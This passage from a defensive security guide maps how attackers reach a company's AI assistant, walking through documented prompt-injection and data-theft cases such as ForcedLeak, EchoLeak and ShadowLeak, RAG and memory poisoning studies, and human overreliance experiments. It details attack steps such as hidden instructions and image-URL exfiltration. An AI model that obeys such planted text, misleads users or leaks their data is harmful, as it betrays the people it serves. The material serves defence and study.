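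The conditions can come from different tools. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets users add tools from different makers to one assistant. A connector to a private database and a connector to the public web may each be harmless alone, but together they complete the trifecta. A single connector can also complete it. For example, a connector for the code-sharing site GitHub could read comments that anyone can post, open private code, and publish changes that outsiders could see.

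The rule treats the combination as dangerous whatever model is in use, but recent results give some reason to doubt that. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, with a feature that automatically screens its actions. An outside firm made 720 attack attempts across 72 scenarios against three Claude models, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that such screening could catch a malicious software package presented as a normal step in the work.

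The test covered coding agents in a limited set of scenarios, so it is weak evidence about an accounts assistant. An owner could use a similar result to judge a path less likely to work, but should still keep it on the map.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It takes its name from a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. As Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, explains, the older rule lets code combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version applies until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

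- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a payment. An agent that needs all three properties should not work on its own. It should at least have a person supervising it or some other reliable check.

Meta gives the example of Email-Bot, an assistant that reads and answers someone's mail. An attacker could send it a spam message with instructions to gather the inbox's private contents and send them back. The designers could block this by letting it read mail only from trusted senders (which removes A), keeping it away from private data (which removes B), or letting it write only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft (which restricts C). An agent may also switch configuration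 partway through a session. It could browse the internet first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The two rules differ most over harm that involves no stolen data. Suppose the building company removed the acknowledgements, links and images, so that no data could leave. The assistant would no longer meet the trifecta's conditions, but it would still have all three of Meta's properties, because it reads strangers' text, works in a sensitive system and prepares payments. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed this broader coverage because the trifecta covers only data theft.

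He also found a gap in Meta's diagram, which marked any two properties together as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without seeing anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, including those that hold no private data. An agent without B can therefore change only things that do not matter much, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

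The clarification makes the rule more consistent, but the result now depends on what the owner counts as sensitive. A company that forgot to count its supplier records could conclude that its assistant passes.

Neither rule protects people from believing a false answer. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence" results that its rule does not address. But if an assistant wrongly tells a clerk in the accounts department that a supplier has confirmed its new bank details, the company can lose as much as if the assistant had changed the details itself. An owner who uses either rule should also ask who acts on the answers and how much one wrong answer could cost.

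Supervision is another weak point. In a study that Anthropic reported alongside its August results, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Managers reviewing payments may be more careful than developers who approve commands all day, but the path should stay on the map even if a person has to click "approve".

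Memory complicates Meta's idea of a session. Each new session starts with an empty context, but if the assistant's notes carry over, untrusted text from earlier sessions may carry over with them. Under the rule, an assistant that keeps notes on supplier emails is still processing untrustworthy inputs even on a day when it reads no email.

### Content the AI reads

Both rules concentrate on text that the AI reads for somebody else, which is the easiest route for an outsider.

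The ForcedLeak attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent for sales and service teams, shows how text from outside a company can reach its AI agent. Companies put a Salesforce form on their websites for potential customers, and the answers go into the customer database. Researchers at the security company Noma Security hid instructions in one of these answers. When an employee later asked the agent about that potential customer, it collected customers' email addresses and put them in the web address of an image. Salesforce blocked images from unknown sites, but its list of approved sites still included one whose domain registration had expired. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a domain cost only $5.

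In the GeminiJack attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, the attacker only had to share a document or calendar invitation with someone at the target company. Brodt and colleagues class it as a zero-click attack, which requires no action from the victim. The accounts assistant does not read calendars, but connecting one later would add another source that strangers can write to.

Untrusted text can also give an attacker control of the underlying system. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* traces one such path through a Google tool that runs an AI agent on GitHub. The agent read public reports of software problems, which anyone could post. The list meant to restrict its tools did not work properly, and a file of login credentials had leaked into a place it could reach. The researchers combined these flaws to get from a public post to full editing rights over a Google cloud project. A map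 that recorded the agent's purpose but not the credentials within its reach would not have shown this path.

### A legitimate user's account or device

An attacker who has stolen a clerk's password, or controls the clerk's laptop, can ask the accounts assistant for every supplier's bank details without hiding instructions in an invoice. The assistant will check that the clerk is allowed to see them. The attacker could find the same details by searching the accounting system, but with the assistant they don't need to learn where everything is.

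The two rules barely cover this route because they treat the user's own requests as trustworthy. The map therefore needs an entry for each group of users, showing what an attacker with one stolen account could obtain through the assistant. The company should also note whether the assistant can do anything for a clerk that the clerk could not do directly. nccdavid gives the example of a model that compares financial records and can read several customers' data at a time, although the ordinary interface shows each customer only their own. Anyone who can question such a model may be able to see other customers' data.

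Some attacks use a person's session without stealing a password. Brodt and colleagues describe the Reprompt attack on Microsoft's Copilot, in which the victim clicked a link whose web address contained the attacker's request. Copilot ran the request in the victim's session and repeatedly fetched new ones from the attacker's server. The owner should check whether a link can start a conversation with the assistant, and should not assume that the user wrote everything in the input box.

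### A tampered connector or extension

A connector can mislead an assistant before anyone asks a question, because the connector's maker writes the tool description that the model receives. Chu warns that a malicious MCP connector can hide instructions in this description and secretly send out data, and that the agent cannot tell it from a legitimate one. A connector can also copy the data that passes through it, as the counterfeit Postmark connector did.

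Other additions create the same problem. Agents can load "skill" files, which explain how to do a particular task. In January 2026, researchers used one to steal files through Claude Cowork. Browser extensions also belong on the map if they can read or alter the page where staff use the assistant.

Suppose the building company buys a connector that links its assistant to the accounting system. The map should show both the text that arrives through the connector and the people who can change the connector. If the maker can update the connector automatically, an intruder in the maker's systems could reach the company's bank details without contacting the company. An inspection before purchase would not detect this, because the malicious update would come later.

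### The control plane

Someone who can edit the platform's settings may not need to deceive the model. *Rogue Agent* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes an attack of this kind on Google's Dialogflow CX. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports that companies use the service for customer support chats, financial services bots and health care assistants.

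A company that builds a chatbot in Dialogflow CX sets out the steps of a conversation in "playbooks". These can include short programs, called Code Blocks, that run during the conversation. Google ran the Code Blocks of all the chatbots in a customer's cloud project in one shared environment. Any of these programs could overwrite system files there, including the file that ran the Code Blocks for all those chatbots.

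An attacker therefore needed permission to edit just one chatbot's playbooks. They could add a Code Block that replaced the shared file with an altered version. From then on, they could read conversations with every chatbot in the project that used Code Blocks, and make those chatbots send any message, such as a request for customers to re-enter their passwords. The environment could also connect freely to the internet, even if the company had set up Google's controls against data leaving its cloud.

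The attacker could then restore the original Code Block so the chatbot's settings looked normal. Google's logs did not record the overwritten file. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a full one in June. Varonis knows of no attack that used the flaw before the fix.

The Hacker News (2026) contrasts this case with the many recent flaws that worked by fooling the model. It advises companies to check which roles and accounts hold the dialogflow.playbooks.update permission, which nominally covered one chatbot but in effect covered many. The name sounds minor, so a company might give the permission to a contractor who writes the chatbot's dialogue.

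Other flaws in Dialogflow CX have let people with limited editing rights gain much broader access. NIST's *CVE-2025-12952 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes one that let someone who could edit a single chatbot's outside connections gain access across the project. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes another, in which an attacker could take over a whole project by importing a specially made playbook. Google fixed that flaw in March 2026.

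Customers could not have found the shared environment by inspecting their own settings, but they could have listed everyone with editing rights and asked what each person could reach if the barriers between chatbots failed. At the building company, that list would include the administrator, the contractor who set up the assistant, and anyone who can edit the template for its standing instructions.

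With all four routes in view, the company can write down the paths that matter most.

| Where the path starts | What happens | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A forged email about new bank details | The assistant summarises it as confirmed, and a clerk updates the record | A payment goes to a thief |
| A comment in the supplier form | The assistant puts the wrong account on a payment, and the manager releases it | A payment goes to a thief |
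| Hidden text in a supplier's PDF | The night account opens the payroll and adds salaries to an acknowledgement | Confidential data leaks |
| A clerk's stolen password | The attacker asks for all suppliers' bank details | Confidential data leaks |
| An altered connector | It copies each record that the assistant looks up | Confidential data leaks |
| The contractor's editing rights | Someone changes the standing instructions | Every user may get false answers |

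### The promptware kill chain

Each row of the table describes one attack from start to finish, but an attack can also lead to others. Brodt and colleagues use "promptware" to mean text, images or sound that make a model behave like malware for an attacker. They divide such attacks into seven stages, adapting the "kill chain" that security specialists use to break an intrusion into steps. They apply these stages to 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

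| Stage | What happens | What would allow it at the building company | Cases (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | A supplier's email, file or form | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its training or instructions | A model that accepts false authority | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out what it can reach | Descriptions of its tools and folders | 1 |
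| Persistence | The text survives for later use | Notes, or files left in the folder | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends the model new instructions | Further emails to the mailbox | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or systems | Acknowledgements that a supplier's own AI reads | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attacker achieves the goal | A changed payment or an email with bank details | 36 |

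Attackers can skip or merge stages. Reconnaissance is rare because most attackers already know which product they are targeting and can plan the steps in advance. Command and control depends on persistence, since the attacker needs something that stays in place to receive new instructions.

Brodt and colleagues give inconsistent totals for attacks that passed through four or more stages, with at least 21 in their abstract and at least 15 in their introduction. Their case-by-case table lists 22, of which 13 had four stages, nine had five and none had more. The figure of 15 matches only the cases from 2025 and January 2026.

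The total depends on a generous definition of persistence. In nine cases, the attacker's text only stayed in an email, document or similar source that the AI might retrieve again. This is a danger for the accounts assistant, which could reread a poisoned invoice every month, but it takes no extra work by the attacker. If this didn't count as persistence, 17 attacks would have four or more stages.

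The researchers conclude that attacks have become longer over time. None of the three cases from 2023 had four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 since then. The increase after 2023 is clear, but the later rise from 58% to 71% is small for so few cases. The researchers also chose prominent cases, and a novel, elaborate attack is more likely to become prominent than a simple one. The figures show what attackers can do with current products but give little evidence of what a typical attack looks like.

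The stages are most useful for mapping when the owner turns them into questions about each path, such as whether the attacker's text could remain after the session and whether the assistant's output goes to another AI. Morris II, a worm researchers demonstrated in March 2024, relied on both. It stayed in the mail that AI email assistants searched, and it got them to copy it into outgoing messages, so that each recipient's assistant could spread it further. If one of the building company's suppliers also used an AI to read its mail, an acknowledgement could carry an attack to that supplier.

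### Common mapping errors

The label "internal document" on a map is often wrong because it reflects who may store files in a location, while the danger depends on who wrote the text. AI can make the text's origin harder to see. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's emails and saves the result in the finance folder. The file now has an employee as its author, but it may contain claims or even an instruction from the supplier's emails. To judge the danger, the owner has to trace the text back to the people who first wrote it.

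Trusting known senders causes a similar error. Limiting the accounts assistant to emails from registered suppliers would keep out most strangers, just as Email-Bot could read only messages from friends. But it would not stop an attacker who had taken over a supplier's mailbox, who would also have real invoices to imitate.

Owners sometimes mark an exit channel as "blocked" when it is only restricted. Anthropic designed Claude's web-reading tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or that came from its search tool, so that an attacker could not make it build an address containing private data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following one link after another. Willison reports that Anthropic has since closed this channel.

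Mapping each agent separately can hide a dangerous combination. The building company's marketing team might have an agent that browses the web but has no access to financial data. If the accounts assistant saves notes in a folder that the marketing agent reads, the two agents together have access to private data and a way to send it outside the company. Chatbots that share an environment, as in the Rogue Agent case, can be linked even when they exchange no files.

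Published attacks make a useful but incomplete checklist. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of an agent they concern and by how quickly the threat develops. Only nine of the 144 classifications (6.3%) were for slow threats to groups of agents, the supply of outside components or the oversight of agents. These threats build up across sessions, lie in the model itself or have no single moment of attack. One person did the classification, so the exact share is uncertain, but a map copied from the literature would probably leave out a supplier that slowly fills the assistant's notes with false details.

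A correct map also goes out of date. ForcedLeak worked because an approved web address had expired, even though nobody at the companies using Agentforce had changed anything. At the building company, the map needs checking whenever someone adds a connector, widens a permission or shares another folder with the assistant. The person approving the change is best placed to check it, because they can still refuse the change.

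## How attackers influence decisions through the AI

Two of the paths on the building company's map end with a payment to a thief, although the assistant cannot pay anyone. In both, an employee relies on false information from the assistant, uses their own permissions and thinks they are doing their job properly.

An attacker can sway a decision without a way to send data out or a tool that changes anything, which makes the attack hard to find afterwards. A typical log shows who asked a question, which records the assistant opened and when it replied, and all of that looks normal in these attacks. The evidence is in the wording of the source and the answer, which a company may not store and probably doesn't read.

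### Altered answers and summaries

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent €0.02 to a customer's account and put instructions for the AI in the transfer's description field. When the customer later asked the assistant for recent transactions, it retrieved the description along with them, followed the instructions, and showed what looked like a request from the bank to log in again. Since the assistant could see the account, the message could mention real transactions.

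Banks tell customers to distrust outside messages and open the app themselves, but here that advice would have led the customer to the phishing message.

Bunq's existing filters against prompt injection detected a crude attempt but missed one written to blend in with ordinary transaction data. The bank has since fixed the flaw. Vissers and Van hamme, who work for Blue41, a security company that was helping bunq, ran the attack under controlled conditions. Their account is good evidence that the attack could work, but it does not show how often it would succeed or that criminals ever tried it. A criminal's attack would have appeared in the bank's records as a tiny incoming payment, a routine question and a permitted lookup.

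Attackers have tried something similar by email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on examples collected by the email security company Barracuda. One was an invoice email with hidden text instructing the AI summarising it to add an urgent task to change a vendor's payment details. The attacker needed only the employee's address to send it. The email looked like an ordinary invoice when opened, but an employee who read only the summary could find the task listed among genuine ones.

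Barracuda also analysed a campaign whose emails targeted both the human reader and the AI assistant. The emails carried a password-protected attachment that led to malware or the theft of login details, and hidden text that could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. The sample came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters based on sender reputation.

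Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The idea is at least a year older than the campaign, since Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. The mail log would show only that the message passed the spam check, but the hidden text remains in the message's source code. An investigator who thinks to look there can find it if the company has kept the email.

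### Scores, rankings and approvals

Some organisations let an AI score or approve items that no person reads. To influence the decision, an attacker has to control the item, which is easy because the attacker usually submitted it.

In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained instructions for any AI checking advertisements to approve this one, with the claim that a compliance team had already validated it. The page's author made 24 attempts to deliver this message, each hidden in a different way or worded to avoid a different filter.

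If the attack succeeded, the scam would reach the public with an approval that looked normal to the advertising company. Unit 42 called the page the first reported real-world example of an injection meant to get past an AI advertisement checker. The page is evidence that scammers are trying this, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an injection fooled a checker in actual use.

Scientific publishing has a better-documented case, though the motives were less plainly criminal. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review) with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a positive review. The instructions were in white or tiny type, and the researchers came from 14 institutions in eight countries. One professor defended the practice as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who hand their work to an AI, which many conferences forbid.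 But an instruction to mention some harmless word would have worked just as well as a trap, without soliciting praise.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Janis Keuper, 2025) tests how well such instructions work, using papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference. Very simple injections produced acceptance scores of up to 100%. However, many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers without any injection, so the attack could change little in those models, and they were of no use as reviewers even without it.

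A conference would have almost no chance of finding the manipulation in its own records, because the reviewer may have pasted the paper into a personal chatbot and the conference receives only the finished review under the reviewer's name. Manipulation is even harder to spot in a score than in a review. A recruiter who sees that a candidate got 8 out of 10 has no text to check for odd wording, and an attacker may need to add only one point to get the candidate an interview.

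### False entries in the assistant's memory

An attacker can also influence an assistant's future answers by planting a false entry in its memory, which the assistant may later treat as the user's own wish.

Microsoft (2026) found ordinary businesses attempting this to promote themselves. Over 60 days, its researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. The links sat behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some requests also tried to make it store whole passages of advertising.

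The user sees the summary they wanted. Microsoft imagines a finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog post. Weeks later, having forgotten the button, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the supplier behind the blog, and the company signs a contract worth millions.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed an answer. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and several attacks reported against Copilot no longer worked when Microsoft tried them. However, free software lets any website owner add such a button, and its makers market it as a way to get cited by AI. A criminal could use the same method to recommend a fraudulent investment site. Even an honest site could become a danger once the assistant treats it as reliable, because the assistant might treat strangers' comments there as reliable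 too.

This attack leaves more traces than the others. The planted request is part of the web address, so it appears in email and web logs, and Microsoft suggests searching those logs for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Users can also usually inspect and delete saved memories. It is harder to connect a click in March with a purchase in May. If the false entry came from a document that the assistant read, as in the attacks on memory that Chu describes, there is no suspicious link to search for.

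### Documents planted where the AI looks things up

Microsoft uses the term grounding for the step in which an assistant searches a collection of documents before it answers. The more common name is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An attacker who targets this step must be able to add or change a document in the collection, for example by editing a wiki page, saving a file in a shared folder or compromising a data supplier.

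*PoisonedRAG* (2024) made this attack well known. Each planted text had two parts. The first resembled the question the attacker expected, so that the search would find the text, and the second stated the false answer as fact. With five planted texts per question in a collection of nearly 2.7 million, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

That result is less alarming than it sounds. Korn (2026) points out in *Architecture Matters* that the system retrieved five texts for each question, so the attacker's five could be all the model read. Such a test measures whether a model repeats the only evidence it has, not whether it would choose the false claim over a true one.

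*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) had already shown that a single planted text per question could be enough. Korn tested the more persuasive version of that attack, in which the planted text also dismisses sources with the right answer as outdated. He used 921 factual questions and four kinds of system, all running GPT-5-mini. For comparison, he also planted a text that simply stated the false answer. The table covers only questions that each system answered correctly when not under attack.

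| Kind of system | How it uses documents | Fooled by a plain false text | Fooled by a crafted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Reads ten passages and answers once | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | Searches as often as it likes before answering | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate | Gives ten agents one passage each and lets them argue | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | Works through about 2,600 passages with small programs | 16.1% | 24.4% |

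The crafted text did better partly because the search nearly always found it, while most of the systems retrieved the plain text only about 61% of the time. But in three of the four systems, most of the difference came from the way the crafted text discredited the other sources. The recursive system resisted best, perhaps because it reasoned more carefully or because one false text among thousands carried little weight. Korn's experiment cannot separate these explanations. The debate system was a poor choice even without an attack, because it failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions.

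*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found another weakness in the original attack. Working systems usually cut documents into short chunks before searching them, then use a second model, a reranker, to pick the chunks that best answer the question. Cutting up a planted document can separate the part that matches the search from the part that misleads the model. On one set of questions with GPT-4o, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 88% of the time without these steps and 13% with them.

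Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for the fuller system, using planted passages that still made sense after the system cut them. It succeeded 92% of the time, and four published defences reduced this only to between 69% and 84%. The attacker in this experiment had models similar to those in the victim's search system, which an outsider might lack. Ordinary engineering seems to stop a careless attacker reasonably well, but a company should not count on it against one who has studied how such systems work. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a wide comparison of defences. Combinations worked better than single methods but left some risk.

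Both tests used models well behind the best available now, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models. A company's questions may also be easier to attack than those in these studies. Korn kept only questions for which the search had already found a correct source. If a clerk asks about a small supplier's payment terms, there may be only one genuine document on the subject, and the search might find little or nothing to contradict a false one.

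The clerk sees a fluent answer, perhaps with a link to an internal file. Following the link will not reveal the tampering, because the file contains the same information. The assistant's log records that it retrieved a relevant document and quoted it accurately. Only the document's history can show who changed it, and no one will check that history unless they doubt the answer.

### Whether propaganda on the web changes chatbots' answers

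Many chatbots now search the open web before answering, and anyone can publish there. Since 2024, researchers have worried that governments publish propaganda on the web mainly for AI systems to find. Most of the debate is about the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers but publish millions of articles a year.

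NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim as a neutral user, as someone who assumed the claim was true, and as someone who wanted help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of the 450 responses, and 56 responses linked to articles on the network's sites. NewsGuard concluded that the network had succeeded in getting its propaganda into Western AI systems.

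In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) saw little sign that the Pravda network had manipulated chatbots in general. They collected 416 responses from four chatbots. Only 5% repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was doubtful. These references appeared mostly when a question was about something reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers therefore attributed them to data voids, subjects on which good information is so scarce that a search finds mainly bad sources.

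Much of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and two of its three ways of asking either assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. Its figure is a fair estimate of how chatbots did when pressed on those claims, but a poor one of what an ordinary user would see. The academic study is a better guide to that, although it covered fewer chatbots and a limited set of topics.

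Neither study can show whether the flood of articles caused the false answers. That would require comparing the same chatbot's answers with and without the articles in its search results. The two explanations also overlap more than the dispute suggests, because a propagandist can look for a data void and fill it. Korn's results fit this view, since a false text was far less effective against systems that consulted more sources.

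The academic explanation is more useful to a company. A flood of articles is unlikely to change what a chatbot says about a famous bank. But when a buyer asks whether an obscure supplier is reliable, there may be a data void that the supplier can fill with a few web pages.

### How far people follow wrong advice

Unless the decision is fully automatic, these attacks fail if the person reading the AI's answer rejects it. Several recent experiments have measured how often people do.

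In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and only 31.5% of those where it was set to be wrong, even though they didn't always consult it. People with a chatbot also felt surer of their answers than those without one.

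In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. This made people much more likely to reject bad advice but did not remove the effect, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own business school.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of feedback most clearly. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a given answer as persuasively as it could, which makes it a good model of an assistant under an attacker's influence. In one experiment, the AI argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average).

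Some participants had an AI that had also been wrong about the first four questions. Among those told the correct answer after each conversation, it talked 21% out of their correct answer to the fifth. Without that feedback, it persuaded 48%. An AI that had been right about the first four persuaded 38% of people without feedback, so its perfect record gave it no measurable advantage. When the fifth question was instead one people felt unsure about, the consistently wrong AI persuaded 89% of those without feedback.

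Argument also made the AI more persuasive. In the experiment with confident participants, conversations with the AI changed 42% of answers across the groups, while a one-line hint from it changed 17%. An attacker who only gets a false figure into a summary may therefore have less influence than one who also affects the assistant's answers to follow-up questions, where it can defend the figure.

People reject a good deal of AI advice, but they are bad at choosing which advice to reject. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right three times out of four. Participants overruled it in about 39% of cases where it was wrong and 28% where it was right. Because correct advice was more common, they introduced more than twice as many errors as they removed. Telling staff to be more sceptical could make this worse unless they also have an independent way to check the advice.

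Expertise helps people somewhat in resisting wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI supplied a wrong label, the tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. Some would have been wrong anyway, but people who saw no AI suggestion did significantly better.

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers solving problems with little at stake, and an accounts clerk who sees a changed bank account can phone the supplier, so the percentages are not reliable forecasts for an office. The finding about feedback probably does apply to offices, which is worrying because people may get late feedback, or none, on the decisions attackers care about. A company may learn that it paid a thief only when the real supplier complains weeks later, and a recruiter never finds out how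 good the rejected candidates were. Human approval is also a weaker safeguard when the approver sees only the same assistant's summary.

Even people who notice that an AI is unreliable may not suspect an attack. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who received feedback could tell that the worst AI was usually wrong, but they thought honest error was about as likely as deliberate deception. An employee who notices a false answer from the assistant may likewise assume it is an ordinary AI mistake, correct it and never tell the security team.

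## How attackers retrieve confidential data through the AI

To steal data through the AI, an attacker needs three things, as in the lethal trifecta: a way to steer the AI, confidential data that the AI is allowed to read, and a channel for sending the data out. The theft fails if any one of these is missing. Swaying a decision takes less, because the attacker only has to get a false answer to someone who believes it.

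Some attackers have no access to the company. They plant text in an email, form or document, and the AI fetches the data for them when an employee next uses the AI. These attackers never see the AI's answer, so finding a way to get the data out can be the hardest part.

Other attackers already have an employee's password or an access token, a digital pass that one program shows another instead of a password. They can ask the AI for the data and read the answer on their own screen, so they need no separate way to send it out. Searching years of email and shared folders by hand could take an intruder days, while an assistant can find and summarise the relevant documents in minutes. Filters that look for planted instructions do not help, because the request appears to come from a legitimate user. According to TechInformed, Microsoft classifies requests designed to extract the full contents of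 sensitive files separately from indirect prompt injection.

### How the data gets out

Microsoft (2025) describes four exit channels that researchers have demonstrated:

- **Images.** The AI puts the stolen data in an image's web address, and the user's browser requests the image automatically.
- **Links.** The address works in the same way, but the user has to click on it.
- **Tools.** The AI writes the data somewhere the attacker can read it, such as a public page on GitHub.
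- **Covert signals.** The AI either uses a tool or doesn't, and the attacker can observe which. Each choice reveals one yes-or-no answer about the data.

Images and links are the easiest routes to exploit, and suppliers have been closing them for years. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot from February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in Amazon Q, its business assistant, by no longer displaying links. Tenable found that Google's Gemini also no longer displayed images and links in the way that had made theft easy.

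Blocking an exit channel works whatever the model does, whereas detecting planted instructions only makes theft less likely. But few companies can block every channel, because their assistants have to load some images and open some pages. Suppliers therefore keep lists of approved sites, and attackers look for ways to send data out through those.

Data can also leave without passing through the company's own computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, a demonstration against Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web to answer long questions. The user had connected Deep Research to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the AI service, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and laptops might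 have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was gone by early August.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of data theft by planted text is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the company's own account.

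The attack began with an email to an employee, who did not have to open it. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot searched the employee's mail and files and retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents. It then followed the email's instructions, picking out the most sensitive information in its context and putting it in the web address of an image. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker.

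On the way, the attack crossed four boundaries.

| Boundary | Protection | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| From outside email into Copilot's context | A classifier that looks for planted instructions | Ordinary work emails also contain requests, and it took this one for an ordinary email |
| From the outsider's text to the company's data, within the context | No firm barrier | The model received both together and followed the email |
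| From the model to the employee's screen | A filter that removes outside links | It did not recognise every form of link |
| From the browser to the internet | A list of sites from which the page may load images | A Microsoft service on the list could fetch other addresses |

Ravia considers the second crossing the most important and calls it an "LLM scope violation". An email from outside the company should not be able to direct how Copilot uses data from inside it. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, because Copilot uses the employee's access to follow an outsider's instructions.

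EchoLeak worked only if the employee asked a question that made Copilot retrieve the email, although Ravia calls it a zero-click attack. The researchers therefore wrote the email to match many common workplace topics. The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had fetched, so what the attacker got would have depended partly on what the employee asked.

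Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed the published material without repeating the attack. They say Microsoft reportedly began removing some links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and added options to stop Copilot using outside messages in certain contexts. These options restore part of the missing boundary, but an assistant that ignores outside mail cannot help a purchasing employee find what a supplier wrote.

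Reddy and Gujral also assessed, without testing them, which defences would stop an automatic leak of this kind. They expected three controls on outgoing requests to work, as well as human review. They did not expect labelling outside text to be enough by itself.

Researchers demonstrated the EchoLeak attack, and no customer is known to have been harmed. Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft runs the service, so it was better placed than any customer to check.

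Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Security knows, no setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Even if customers could not have blocked the attacker's route, they could have limited the loss. Microsoft lets companies label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them, which should have kept the attacker from getting at least some of those files' contents.

Such attacks continued after the fix. In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot. As in the Reprompt attack, the victim had to click a link containing the attacker's request. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and put the result in an image address. A safeguard meant to make the image harmless took effect only after the browser had requested it. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, passed the request on to the attacker, so the data again left through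 a trusted Microsoft service. In August 2026, Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw found by Varonis that could also be exploited through a prepared link, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

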